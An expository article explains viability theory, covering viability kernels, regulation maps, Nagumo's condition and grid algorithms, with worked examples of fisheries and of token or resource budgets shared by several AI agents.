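# Specifying safe operating regions for multi-agent AI systems using viability theory

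## What is a viability kernel?

Viability theory is a branch of mathematics that studies steerable systems that must stay within limits, such as a fishery that must not collapse or an aircraft that must not stall. The viability kernel is the set of all states from which the system can stay within its limits forever. From any state outside the kernel, the system will eventually breach its limits, however well anyone steers it.

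The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin founded viability theory. Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre trace it in *Viability Theory* (2011) to a 1976 attempt to translate the title of Jacques Monod's book *Chance and Necessity* into mathematics. Chance became a law of motion that allows several futures from the same starting point, and necessity became a set of limits that the actual future must respect at every instant. Aubin had in mind economies and living systems, where the conditions for survival are often much easier to name than a goal that anybody is maximising. He introduced the viability kernel at a 1985 meeting in honour of the mathematician Ky Fan, according to *The Viability Kernel Algorithm for Computing Value Functions* (Aubin and Frankowska, 1995). In 1991 he published a book also called *Viability Theory*, and the 2011 volume serves as its second edition.

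People who deploy several AI agents on one compute budget, energy reserve or fishery might want a viability kernel because it would show them, while there is still time to act, whether the agents can avoid depleting the resource. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) found that groups of language-model agents often exhausted a shared resource within a few rounds.

### Five agents and a renewable stock

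GovSim, a test bed by Piatti and colleagues, includes a simulated lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, five agents each decide how much to catch, and the remaining fish double by the next month, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses and yields nothing more. A small variant of this lake illustrates how viability theory works. It keeps GovSim's numbers and adds the requirement that each agent get at least 4 units of fish a round.

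The *state* of a system is the list of numbers that, with the agents' later actions, determines how the system evolves. For the lake one number will do, the stock x before the harvest. The *action* is what the agents do in a round. Here it consists of five catches, although only their total, H, affects the stock. The *dynamics* are the rule that leads from one state to the next:

next stock = min(100, 2(x − H))

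A *policy* is a rule for choosing the action based on the state, such as "each agent takes 4 units" or "each agent takes a tenth of the stock".

The *constraint set*, K, contains all states that satisfy the stated limits at this moment. In the lake, the stock must be at least 5, and each of the five agents must get at least 4 units, so the harvest H must be at least 20. The second limit applies to the action, so it has to be translated into a limit on states. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (De Lara, Ocaña and colleagues, 2011) starts from the acceptable pairs of state and action and keeps every state that has at least one acceptable action. The agents cannot harvest more than the stock, so a stock below 20 has no acceptable harvest, and K is the interval [20, 100]. A stock of 8, for example, is above the collapse level but outside K because it is too small to feed five agents.

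### The definition in symbols

When time runs in rounds, the dynamics take the form

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), for t = 0, 1, 2, …

where u(t) is the action in round t. The viability kernel is then

The viability kernel of a set K, written Viab(K), is the set of starting states x₀ in K from which some sequence of acceptable actions keeps the state x(t) in K for every t ≥ 0.

In continuous time, the dynamics give a velocity instead of a next state, x′(t) = f(x(t), u(t)). The definition of the kernel stays the same, with t ranging over all non-negative numbers. Aubin usually writes the dynamics more generally as a *differential inclusion*, x′(t) ∈ F(x(t)), where F(x) is the set of all velocities available to the system at x. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026), a proposal for controlling AI agents while they run, uses the definition in this general form.

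A starting point in K belongs to the viability kernel if some path from it stays in K, even if other paths leave. Aubin and colleagues illustrate this with two starting points inside K. Every path from the first eventually leaves K, so that point is outside the kernel. The second is in the kernel because one path from it stays in K, although another leaves. Membership therefore means that the agents can still stay safe, but it doesn't predict that they will choose to.

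Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy by trial and error, use the same set but have to allow for chance. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) defines the kernel as the states from which some policy avoids failure with probability one. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as the states for which the infimum, over all policies, of the probability of ever breaking a limit is zero. The two definitions usually agree, but they can differ where policies can bring the risk arbitrarily close to zero and none can eliminate it.

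### Within the limits and already doomed

To find the kernel of the lake, suppose first that the agents take only what they need, H = 20. The stock then repeats itself exactly when

x = 2(x − 20), which gives x = 40.

The stock's distance from 40 doubles every round, because 2(x − 20) − 40 = 2(x − 40). A stock slightly above 40 climbs until it reaches the cap, and a stock slightly below 40 falls faster each round.

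| Stock at the start | After 1 round | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 38 | 36 | 32 | 24 | 8 | need cannot be met |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 41 | 42 | 44 | 48 | 56 | 72 | 100 |

No other policy can save a stock of 39, because the agents must take at least 20, and taking more leaves a smaller stock for the next round, which never helps. The kernel is therefore [40, 100]. One line of algebra is enough to find this kernel, but most systems of practical interest need numerical algorithms.

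Stocks from 20 up to, but not including, 40 are *doomed states*: they satisfy the limits now, but no policy can keep them within the limits. Checking the present limits therefore does not show that a state is safe. From a stock of 39, all five agents get their full 4 units for five rounds, and a monitor that compared the stock and the catches with the limits would find nothing wrong until the sixth. Longer tests do not solve this problem, because a stock of 39.995 feeds everyone for twelve rounds, the full length of a GovSim run, and fails in the thirteenth.

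The agents' need for fish dooms these stocks. If the agents could stop fishing for a while, any stock of 5 or more would recover, and the kernel would coincide with the constraint set. A larger need shrinks the kernel. A total need of N units raises the threshold to 2N, and if N exceeds 50, no stock is viable. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) uses a GovSim fishery in which five agents need a total of 35 fish a round. Its prompts include a warning that the resource will collapse if total need exceeds what the current stock can regrow. With doubling, a stock of x can regrow a harvest of x/2, so the warning describes the edge of the kernel, at 70 fish.

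One of that study's settings also shows why "for every t" matters. The lake's capacity shrinks from 100 to 65, and half of 65 is less than 35, so the lake alone could not feed five agents indefinitely. But all five can last the game's twelve rounds if they save some of the early surplus.

Models of real resources also contain doomed states. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) models a lake and the farms beside it, whose phosphorus feeds algae. The limits protect both the water and the farmers' livelihood. From some states inside those limits, one or the other will fail even under the most severe control.

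### Which actions keep the system in the kernel

Knowing that a safe policy exists is of little use without knowing which actions belong to it. The *regulation map* lists, for each state in the kernel, the actions that keep the system in the kernel. The lake must hold at least 40 after it doubles, so the agents must leave at least 20 units in the water:

R(x) = all H with 20 ≤ H ≤ x − 20.

At a stock of 100, the agents may take 20 to 80 units. At 60 they may take 20 to 40, and at 40 they must take exactly 20. The width of the range, x − 40, measures how much freedom they have left. Aubin (1982) remarked in *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory* that larger sets of permitted controls make a system's regulation more flexible and so more robust. Massiani and colleagues build on later work that measures the robustness of a state by counting its viable actions.

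The map allows some harvests that look reckless. The five agents can take 80 units from a full lake, cutting the stock to 40 in one round, and remain in the kernel if each takes exactly 4 units per round from then on. The calculation assumes that all five follow one joint policy. If some of them may take more than their share, fewer stock levels are safe.

A set is *invariant* under a given policy if the system never leaves it once inside. The kernel [40, 100] is invariant if each agent always takes 4 units. It is not invariant if each always takes 10, even though a full lake can sustain that harvest indefinitely. Starting from 90, the stock falls to 80, 60 and then 20, which is too few fish for the next harvest. Invariance therefore depends on the policy, while viability requires only that a suitable policy exist. Any policy that always chooses from the regulation map makes the kernel invariant.

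The kernel is also the largest set of states from which an operator can guarantee that the system will stay within its limits. To guarantee this from a given state, the operator needs a policy that works from there, and any state with such a policy belongs to the kernel by definition. Conversely, every state in the kernel has such a policy, and the path that follows it never leaves the kernel, because the rest of the path from any point also stays within the limits. De Lara and colleagues express this by describing the kernel as the union of all *viability domains*, which are sets where every state has an acceptable action that leads back into the set. An operator who declared only stocks of 60 and above to be safe would be right that those stocks are safe, but would exclude others on which the agents could live indefinitely. An operator who set the threshold at 30 would include the stock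 of 39, which is outside the kernel.

### Nagumo's condition

In 1942, the mathematician Mitio Nagumo showed how to tell whether a set is viable in continuous time without following every path forever. A system that moves continuously can leave a closed set only through its boundary, so we only need to check its direction of motion there.

Take first a system without controls, x′ = f(x), with f continuous and K closed. Nagumo's theorem states that a solution starting anywhere in K can remain in K, at least for some time, if and only if

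f(x) ∈ T_K(x) for every x in K.

T_K(x) is the *tangent cone* to K at x, the set of directions in which one can move from x and stay in K to first order. A direction v belongs to the cone if, for some sequence of step sizes h shrinking to zero, the distance from x + hv to K vanishes faster than h. At an interior point, every direction qualifies. On a smooth stretch of boundary, the cone is a half-space of directions that point inward or run along the boundary, and at a convex corner it narrows to a wedge. The condition therefore rules out velocities that point out of K. If K is bounded, or if f grows at most linearly, the solution can stay in K for all time. Other mathematicians rediscovered the theorem many times over the following twenty years, apparently unaware of Nagumo's proof, as Aubin notes in *The Method of Characteristics Revisited*.

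With controls, it is enough that at each point some available action has a velocity in the tangent cone. *Viable Control of an Epidemiological Model* (2015), a paper on fumigation against a mosquito-borne disease, states this condition for a broad class of systems with continuous dynamics and convex sets of available velocities. Control barrier functions express a closely related condition as an inequality.

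The same test applies to a continuous-time version of the lake. Suppose the stock grows at a rate of half its size per unit of time, so that x′ = x/2 − H, with H again at least 20. The interval [20, 100] fails the test because the velocity at its lower end is at most 10 − 20 = −10, which points out of the interval whatever the agents do. The interval [40, 100] passes. At its lower end, a harvest of 20 gives a velocity of exactly zero, which the condition allows, and at its upper end, any harvest of 50 or more keeps the stock from rising past 100. Since every stock below 40 must shrink, [40, 100] is again the kernel.

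When time runs in rounds, one has to check that every state in the set, not only those on the boundary, has an acceptable action whose result also lies in the set. De Lara and colleagues point out this difference from continuous time. For example, if the agents take 75 units from a stock of 90, the next stock is 30, and the lake has gone from well inside the kernel to a doomed state in one step.

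### Viability, optimality and stability

Optimal control, the better-known way of choosing among possible paths, scores each path and looks for the best. According to Aubin, this assumes a decision-maker, some information about the future, and a decision made once and for all at the start. Viability theory rules out only the paths that break a limit and leaves the choice among the rest open.

The two can conflict. To get the largest total catch over twelve rounds, a group starting with a full lake would take 50 units in each of the first eleven rounds and all 100 in the last. That comes to 650 units, compared with 600 for a group that takes 50 every round. The first group meets every agent's need in every round but leaves the lake empty.

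A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score whenever the system fails. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved under mild assumptions that there is always a finite penalty at or above which the best-scoring policy avoids failure wherever failure is avoidable, and no safe policy scores better. The result covers objectives with no fixed end date in which later rewards count for less. Calculating the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible. Many learning methods also add a bonus for varied behaviour to the objective. Massiani and colleagues showed in their later paper that penalties can then approximate the safe solution as closely as one likes, but that no finite penalty reproduces it exactly.

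Viability also differs from stability. A rest point is stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance. When the agents take 20 units a round, a stock of 40 is an unstable rest point because any deviation from it doubles each round, but it is still in the kernel. If the agents instead took 60 per cent of the stock each round, the stock would fall by 20 per cent a round towards a stable rest point at zero. A stock can remain viable without settling at any level. For example, harvests of 70, 20 and 20 take a full lake from 100 to 60, then 80, then back to 100, and the agents can repeat this cycle indefinitely.

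Fisheries policy has relied heavily on rest points. At the 2002 World Summit in Johannesburg, governments pledged to manage fish stocks by their maximum sustainable yield, the largest constant catch that a stock at equilibrium can replace. For the five-agent lake that yield is 50 units, but a fixed harvest of 50 ruins a lake that starts at 90. De Lara and colleagues proposed a replacement based on viability, the largest minimum catches that fishers can guarantee forever from present stocks if they adapt each year's catch to the state of the ecosystem.

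They calculated these catches for Peruvian anchovy and hake with a simple two-species model that leaves out random shocks such as El Niño. Starting from the 1971 stocks, the fishery could in theory have guaranteed 5,399,000 tonnes of anchovy and 56,800 tonnes of hake every year, while keeping at least 7 million tonnes of anchovy and 200,000 tonnes of hake in the water. Actual catches in 1971 were very high, and the stocks then spent fourteen years well below those minimum levels.

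## How are safe limits written down for a system of agents?

Before anyone can compute a kernel for a real system, someone has to decide which quantities make up the state, which limits apply, what the agents may do, how long a round lasts, and for how many rounds the limits must hold. These choices were already made in the five-agent lake example. Each one affects which states count as safe.

A limit usually pairs an indicator, which someone can measure, with a threshold. De Lara, Gajardo and Ramírez (2009), in *Viable harvest of monotone bioeconomic models*, write the acceptable pairs of state x and action u as those that satisfy

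L₁(x, u) ≥ l₁, …, L_p(x, u) ≥ l_p

with one indicator L and one threshold l per limit. Preservation limits, such as the lake's minimum stock of 5, become easier to meet when the agents harvest less. Production limits, such as each agent's 4 units, become harder to meet. The lake's doomed states come from its production limits.

De Lara (2012) points out in *Control Theory and Viability Methods for the Sustainable Management of Natural Resources* that limits on actions are easier to handle than limits on states. A manager sets actions directly, whereas the present state results from all past actions.

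### A fishery with two state variables

Béné, Doyen and Gabay (2000), in *A Viability Analysis for a Bio-Economic Model*, worked through all these choices for a simple fishery. Their state has two variables, the fish stock x and the fishing effort e, which one can think of as the number of boats at work:

x′ = r x (1 − x/l) − q e x

e′ = u, with u⁻ ≤ u ≤ u⁺

Here r is the growth rate of the fish, l is the largest stock the waters can support, and q is the share of the stock that one unit of effort catches per year. The action u is the rate at which effort changes. Owners cannot build a fleet or take it out of service instantly, so effort is part of the state, along with anything else that carries over from one moment to the next.

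The limits express the aims of a government that wants both fish and a fishing industry:

x ≥ x_min

0 ≤ e ≤ e_max

p q e x − c e − C ≥ 0

The last line requires that the fishery never run at a loss. Here p is the price of fish, c is the cost of a unit of effort, and C is a fixed cost. This requirement also protects the fish, because no amount of effort is profitable once the stock falls to c/(pq).

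The kernel depends on whether the fishery can break even at a steady stock. With a large enough fleet, it can do so only if

r ≥ r* = 4pq²lC / (pql − c)²

The steady profit is highest when the fish stock is halfway between c/(pq) and l, and r* is the growth rate at which this maximum profit just covers the fixed cost. If the stock's growth rate is below r*, the kernel is empty.

Some made-up numbers show the other possibilities. Let l = 100, r = 1, q = 0.01, p = 1, c = 0.2 and C = 12. Then r* is 0.75, and the fishery breaks even at two steady states, a stock of 80 with an effort of 20 and a stock of 40 with an effort of 60. If owners can expand a small fleet quickly enough, the size of the kernel depends on the largest possible effort:

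| Largest possible effort | Viability kernel | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | Empty | The fleet cannot keep covering the fixed cost |
| 20 to 60 | The whole constraint set | The fleet is too small to overfish |
| Above 60 | Part of the constraint set | The fleet can overfish and takes time to shrink |

In the last case, suppose that owners can cut effort by at most 10 units a year. At an effort of 80, the fishery breaks even with a stock of 35, but it needs a stock of about 52.5 to be viable. With a stock of 45, it makes a profit and meets every limit, but it will later make a loss even if owners cut effort as fast as they can. On the overfishing edge of the kernel, the regulation map contains only that fastest cut, while away from the edges managers can choose between different changes in effort.

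The smallest safe stock therefore depends on fleet size, and a single stock threshold would either include some non-viable states or exclude some viable ones.

Fisheries remain the main application of viability theory in resource management. *A Survey of Applications of Viability Theory* (Oubraham and Zaccour, 2018) reviews its use for renewable resources. The version in Oubraham's *Essays on Ecological and Economic Viability of Agricultural Systems* (2021) covers 78 papers, including 38 on fisheries, 14 on other wild species, 9 on farming, 6 on climate change and 4 on forests. About half of the papers use values estimated from real situations, and a third allow for uncertainty. Few set limits that protect jobs or other social goods.

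### More than safe and unsafe

A kernel divides states into two classes, but states within a class can differ in important ways. *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states* (Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues, 2016) divides states more finely, for the study of the Earth's climate and ecosystems. It starts with a desirable region, which corresponds to the constraint set, and a default path that the system follows when nobody manages it. It then classifies states by whether the system stays in the desirable region by default, whether management can keep it there, and whether it can reach a better region.

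| Region | Can the system stay desirable? | Can it reach a shelter? |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter | Yes, without management | Already there |
| Glade | Yes, with management | Yes, without leaving the desirable region |
| Lake | Yes, with management | Only by way of undesirable states |
| Backwater | Yes, with management | No |
| Rest of the upstream | Not without a breach | Yes |
| Rest of the downstream | Only after a breach, with management | No |
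| Eddy | Only for repeated spells | No |
| Abyss | No, it ends in a trench | No |
| Trench | Never again | No |

Shelters, glades, lakes and backwaters together roughly make up the viability kernel. The match is not exact because Heitzig and colleagues also require that tiny disturbances cannot push the system out. *Lake* is their metaphor and does not refer to the five agents' fishing ground.

Suppose each of the five agents takes 8 units a round unless someone intervenes. Stocks above 80 then grow, so they form a shelter. Stocks above 40 and up to 80 form a glade, because they do not stay safe by default, but the agents can take less and let the stock climb past 80. The kernel includes stocks of both 50 and 90, but only the stock of 90 is safe if the software that restrains the agents fails.

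The scheme also distinguishes states outside the kernel by whether the agents can restore viability and how much they must give up to do so. From a stock of 39, they can do this by taking 19 units instead of 20 once, because the remaining 20 double to 40. If they wait until the stock falls to 24, they must give up 16 units instead of 1. A stock of 4 has collapsed and cannot recover.

Béné and colleagues measure such differences by the *time of crisis*, the shortest total time that the fishery must spend at a loss. This time is zero inside the kernel, finite where the fishery can recover, and infinite where the stock will fall below its minimum whatever the managers do. *Defining viable recovery paths toward sustainable fisheries* (Martinet, Thebaud and Doyen, 2007) used the same idea to compare recovery paths for a shellfish stock in the Bay of Biscay with the stock's actual recovery.

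An operator sometimes has to choose between avoiding any breach now and being safe later. Heitzig and colleagues illustrate this with two plants that compete for the same land. Harvest limits can keep the less productive plant's yield acceptable, but only while somebody enforces them. Switching to the more productive plant would make management unnecessary but would cause a period of poor harvests. Calculating the kernel does not show which option is better.

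Environmental scientists use the phrase *safe operating space* for the conditions within which humanity can live securely. Heitzig and colleagues argue that the shelters are the most natural fit for the phrase. They define five levels of boundary, which for the five agents include the stated limits at a stock of 20, the edge of the manageable region at 40 and the edge of the shelters at 80. *Safe* could refer to any of these boundaries, so a specification has to state which one it uses. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) automates the classification.

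### A shared token budget

Language-model providers charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents 63 incidents from 2023 to 2026 in which language-model agents overspent. A single loop of failed retries can cost thousands of dollars before an operator notices. The incidents come from public reports on software projects, so they do not show how common overspending is.

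Suppose that five agents share a budget of b units, with a thousand tokens to the unit, and that each must spend at least 4 units a round to do its work. If H is their total spending, then

b(t+1) = b(t) − H(t), with H(t) ≥ 20 and b(t) ≥ H(t)

Nothing replenishes this budget. Every round uses up at least 20 units, so any budget eventually runs out, and the infinite-horizon kernel is empty.

The *horizon* is the length of time for which the limits must hold. Over 12 rounds, the agents need at least 12 × 20 = 240 units, and any budget of that size is enough if each agent spends exactly 4 units a round. A longer horizon has very different effects on the fish and on the tokens:

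| Rounds in which every agent must get 4 units | Smallest sufficient fish stock | Smallest sufficient token budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 30 | 40 |
| 3 | 35 | 60 |
| 6 | 39.4 | 120 |
| 12 | 39.99 | 240 |
| No end | 40 | None |

Finite-horizon kernels can only shrink as the horizon grows, and De Lara and colleagues use them as outer approximations of the infinite-horizon kernel in their study of Peruvian fisheries. For the fish, the twelve-round kernel is nearly the same as the infinite-horizon kernel. The kernel for the tokens depends entirely on the horizon, so the number of rounds left, k, becomes part of the state. For example, a budget of 200 units is viable with 10 rounds left but not with 11. With b units left, the agents may spend between 20 and b − 20(k − 1) units in the current round.

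A finite horizon also allows the agents to finish with nothing left. An operator who wants 60 units to remain has to add that as a limit on the final state, which raises the starting requirement to 300. In *Sustainability of an economy with an exhaustible resource*, Martinet and Doyen similarly combine guaranteed consumption with a stock that the economy must preserve at all times.

Deadlines introduce limits that apply only at a certain date. De Lara gives the example of a ceiling on carbon dioxide, which can apply only in a target year or in every year until then. Suppose that each of the five agents has a job that takes 48 units of tokens, is due by the end of round 12, and can absorb at most 8 units a round. The state must now include wᵢ, the work that agent i has left. With k rounds to go, all five can finish exactly when

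wᵢ ≤ 8k for every agent, and w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ + w₅ ≤ b

The starting requirement is again 240 units. But an agent that has done no work by the start of round 8 will miss its deadline, even though it has not yet broken any limit, because the five rounds left are enough for only 40 units of work. A retry loop is dangerous because it reduces b without reducing the work left.

Existing budget controls cover part of this specification. *Agent Contracts* (2026) describes each agent's task by several terms, including its resources, time limits and success criteria. When an agent delegates work, the budgets of its sub-agents must add up to no more than its own. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) extends this kind of rule to systems whose parts can lose contact with each other. The rule stops sub-agents from jointly exceeding the delegating agent's budget,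 but it does not ensure that each budget is large enough. For example, an agent with 150 units can give five sub-agents 30 units each, but none of them could then complete a job that needs 48.

The time step also matters when agents share a budget. In eleven of Khan's incidents, several sub-agents drew on one budget at the same time. If each checks the balance before the others' charges arrive, each sees enough money and together they overspend. The state must therefore include money that agents have committed but not yet paid. Khan's software reserves a cautious estimate of the cost before each call to a model. This gives no firm guarantee for models that reason before answering, because providers also bill for hidden reasoning tokens, which the usual output cap does not limit.

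Some computing resources can renew, as the fish do. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) mentions compute capacity and rate-limited services as shared resources whose use now affects how much is available later. If an allowance renews, its infinite-horizon kernel need not be empty.

### What is hard to write down

The token example assumes that the operator can dictate how many tokens each agent uses. Language-model agents usually choose their own actions, based on instructions, earlier messages and stored notes. If the operator can influence them only through instructions, this context belongs in the state because, like the fishing fleet, it carries over and affects what happens next. But a context can run to many thousands of tokens, while Oubraham and Zaccour found that resource models generally have fewer than three state variables and that going beyond four is very hard. Whoever writes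 the specification can leave the context out and treat the agents' choices as unknown within bounds, but this usually makes the safe set smaller.

Other harms have no measured variable. A token balance does not show whether an agent has disclosed a customer's data or given bad advice, and no threshold on tokens will prevent either.

Even a carefully measured indicator can be the wrong one. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, which advises on fishing quotas, had a precautionary rule that each year permitted as much fishing as would keep the next year's mass of mature fish above a threshold, subject to a cap on the death rate from fishing. De Lara reports that this rule is never sustainable for species that mature late, such as hake. *Is a management framework based on spawning-stock biomass indicators sustainable?* (De Lara, Doyen and colleagues, 2007) finds that the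 mass of mature fish is a sufficient indicator only when young fish newly joining the stock contribute much of it. Otherwise managers also need to track something else.

Setting thresholds also involves value judgements. Viability theory does not require combining fish, income and jobs into one score, but someone still has to decide how much of each is enough. For example, raising every agent's guaranteed catch from 4 units to 5 would make a stock of 45 unviable, even though the fish and their environment had not changed.

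Oubraham and Zaccour note that the method works well with several stakeholders as long as they can coordinate when they draw up the limits. Users of AI agents may be unable to do so. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) describes assistants that share a rate-limited service on behalf of different users, without knowing each other or being able to negotiate. Someone else, most likely the provider, would then have to choose whose needs the limits guarantee.

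### When the kernel is empty

If the kernel is empty, no policy can keep the system within the limits over the chosen horizon from any starting state in the model. More capable agents or a better controller would help only if they made new actions possible.

Knowing how long the system can last is still useful. *The method of characteristics revisited. A viability approach* proves for continuous time that if the constraint set is closed and bounded and its kernel is empty, there is a finite longest survival time. The states that achieve it form the *viability core*. A token budget of at most 300 units also has a finite longest survival time, 15 rounds, which only a full budget achieves.

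The specifier can respond by relaxing the limits. Heitzig and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis with a less ambitious desirable region. In the fishery example above, a growth rate of 0.7 would leave the kernel empty because it is below r*, which is 0.75. If the government tolerated losses of up to 1 unit a year, r* would fall to about 0.69, and a large enough fleet would have a viable state again. For the token budget, the operator could promise 12 rounds instead of indefinite service.

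Another option is to widen the set of permitted actions. If the agents could use a model that did the same work with half the tokens, 12 rounds would require 120 units instead of 240. But the budget would still run out eventually unless the agents could also stop using tokens. Similarly, allowing faster changes in fishing effort doesn't help a fishery whose growth rate is below r*, though it can enlarge a kernel that already exists.

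The remaining option is to change the dynamics. If five agents each use 4 units per round and the operator adds 20 units to the token budget after every round, the agents can continue forever from a starting budget of 20. A single refill of 240 units adds only 12 rounds.

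## How is a viability kernel computed?

To compute a viability kernel, a program starts with every state that satisfies the limits and deletes those from which no action keeps the system within the set. These deletions can leave other states without such an action, so the program repeats the step until there are no more states to delete. The remaining states form the kernel.

### The finite case

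If the system has finitely many states and actions, the method fits in a few lines:

```
S ← all states that satisfy the limits
repeat
    D ← all states x in S for which no acceptable action u has f(x, u) in S
    S ← S without D
until D is empty
return S
```

Each pass except the last deletes at least one state, so the program must stop. Every state it returns has an action that leads to a returned state, so the returned states form a viability domain.

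The set that remains is also the largest viability domain. Any viability domain V that satisfies the limits lies inside S at the start. As long as it does, each state in V has an action that leads into V and therefore into S, so the next pass keeps that state. The program therefore never deletes a viable state. A pass leaves a set unchanged exactly when the set is a viability domain, so mathematicians call the kernel the *largest fixed point* of the deletion step. The program can then derive the regulation map directly from the kernel.

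The same loop works when chance affects the next state. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* keeps a state only if some action leads back into the remaining set with probability one.

Suppose stocks and catches in the five-agent lake come in whole units. The program can start with every stock from the collapse level of 5 up to 100 and apply the agents' needs when it deletes stocks. The smallest permitted harvest, 20, leaves the most fish, so each pass keeps a stock x if 2(x − 20) is at least the smallest stock still in the set.

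| Pass | Stocks deleted | Smallest stock left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 5 |
| 1 | 5 to 22 | 23 |
| 2 | 23 to 31 | 32 |
| 3 | 32 to 35 | 36 |
| 4 | 36 and 37 | 38 |
| 5 | 38 | 39 |
| 6 | 39 | 40 |
| 7 | None | 40 |

Starting from the constraint set [20, 100] gives successive lower bounds of 20, 30, 35, 38, 39 and 40, and the same kernel. Each pass checks one round further ahead. The first pass removes a stock of 22 because one harvest would collapse it. A stock of 39 can supply the agents for five rounds, so it isn't removed until the sixth pass.

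### When the loop never finishes

If the agents can catch fractions of a unit, the smallest stock left after a pass, a′, depends on the smallest stock before it, a:

a′ = 20 + a/2

The bound moves from 5 to 22.5, 31.25, 35.6, 37.8 and so on. Its distance from 40 halves with every pass but never reaches zero. In the limit, the sets shrink to the kernel. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (Liniger and Lygeros, 2017) gives general conditions for this convergence. The constraint set must be closed, and a tiny change of state must not suddenly enlarge the set of possible next states.

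A program can run only a finite number of passes. After ten, it has deleted every stock below about 39.97, but some of the remaining stocks are still unsafe. A stock of 39.98, for example, can feed the agents for only ten rounds. Rungger and Tabuada (2016), in *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems*, credit this iteration to the control theorist Dimitri Bertsekas and warn that the sets from early passes generally provide no policy that keeps the system within its limits. The result is exact only if two successive passes give the same set.

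The set after ten passes is an *outer approximation*, which contains the whole kernel and may also include doomed states. An operator can use it to show that a state is doomed, because every state outside it is, but not to show that a state is safe. Showing safety requires an *inner approximation*, which lies entirely inside the kernel. If the inner approximation is also a viability domain, it has its own regulation map, and the agents can stay in it without knowing the rest of the kernel.

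A program can build such a set by starting with a small set that is known to be safe and growing it. In the lake, the agents can keep the stock steady at any level from 80 to 100. They can reach that range in one round from any stock of 60 or more, so the program adds stocks from 60 to 80. The next passes lower the bound to 50, 45 and 42.5. Each set is a viability domain because every added stock has a harvest that leads into the previous set. The program can therefore stop after any pass and still give a valid certificate. *Computing Controlled Invariant Sets of Nonlinear Control-Affine Systems* (2023) calls this approach *inside-out* and the deletion loop *outside-in*. The inside-out approach finds only states that can reach the initial set, so it can miss a separate part of the kernel.

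Rungger and Tabuada obtain an inner approximation from the deletion loop itself. They keep a state only if some action leads to a point at least ρ inside the remaining set, and they stop when a pass moves the boundary by no more than ρ. In the lake, a margin of 1 unit gives bounds of 23, 32, 36.5, 38.75, 39.875 and 40.4375. The last step is shorter than 1, so the program stops. From a stock of 40.4375, the agents can reach 40.875, which is still in the set. The approximation excludes the viable stocks between 40 and 40.4375.

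Rungger and Tabuada proved their result for linear systems with bounded disturbances, and *Computing robust control invariant sets of constrained nonlinear systems* (2020) uses a similar margin and stopping rule for nonlinear systems. If the kernel is very thin, a margin can remove all of it, so an empty result shows only that no set is safe with that margin.

### Saint-Pierre's grid algorithm

Most models of physical systems run in continuous time and have infinitely many states. Patrick Saint-Pierre adapted the deletion loop to them in *Approximation of the viability kernel* (1994). His algorithm replaces the constraint set with a grid of points and continuous time with short steps of length Δt.

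From a grid point x, an action u moves the system to roughly x + f(x, u)Δt, which usually falls between grid points. The algorithm therefore enlarges the dynamics. It counts as a possible successor every grid point within a distance

h + (Ml/2)(Δt)²

of the calculated position. Here h is the greatest distance from any state to its nearest grid point. The other term covers the error from treating a curved path as straight for one step, where M is the system's greatest speed and l limits how quickly its velocity changes from one state to another. The program then runs the deletion loop on the grid.

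Saint-Pierre proved that the result converges to the true kernel if h and Δt shrink together in a suitable way. His theorem requires the available velocities at each state to form a convex set and to vary at a limited rate between states. *An Algorithm for Viability Kernels in Hoelderian Case* (Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre, 1993) had already proved convergence under a weaker smoothness condition. Its proof first replaces continuous time with steps, then replaces the constraint set with finite sets.

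The enlargement keeps the program from deleting viable states just because their successors miss the grid, but it also keeps some states that are not viable. In the continuous-time version of the lake, the stock x changes at the rate x/2 − H. If the harvest rate H can range from 20 to 50, then l is 1/2 and M is 40. When the stock is below 40, even the smallest harvest makes it fall by (40 − x)Δt/2 in a step. If this drop is smaller than the enlargement, the program counts x as its own successor and never deletes it.

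| Grid spacing | Time step | Smallest stock the program keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 31 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 39.1 |

The true bound is 40. With a grid spacing of 1, shortening the time step makes the result worse, because the stock moves so little in one step that the enlargement hides its decline, and the program then deletes nothing. Making the grid a hundred times finer and the time step ten times shorter reduces the error from 9 units to 0.9.

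*Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions* (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017) uses the algorithm to apply the classification of Heitzig and colleagues to a small model of the climate and the economy. The model's three variables are the carbon people have added to the atmosphere, yearly economic output, and accumulated knowledge of renewable energy. The limits allow at most 345 billion tonnes of added carbon and require output of at least $40 trillion a year. Governments can halve the basic growth rate of 3 per cent, promote renewable energy, or do both.

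Output and knowledge in this model can grow without bound, but a grid must be finite. Kittel and colleagues therefore replaced each variable x with x/(x_mid + x), which lies between 0 and 1 and gives the best resolution near a chosen value, x_mid. The system also moves thousands of times faster in some regions than in others, so no single time step suits every region. They divided each velocity by its length plus a small constant, which makes the system move at nearly the same speed almost everywhere. This changes the system's speed along each path but not the path itself, so the kernel stays the same.

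They estimated that, from the world's current state, governments can respect both limits by restraining growth indefinitely. To reach a state that needs no further management, governments would have to exceed the carbon limit for a time. They will have this choice only for a limited time.

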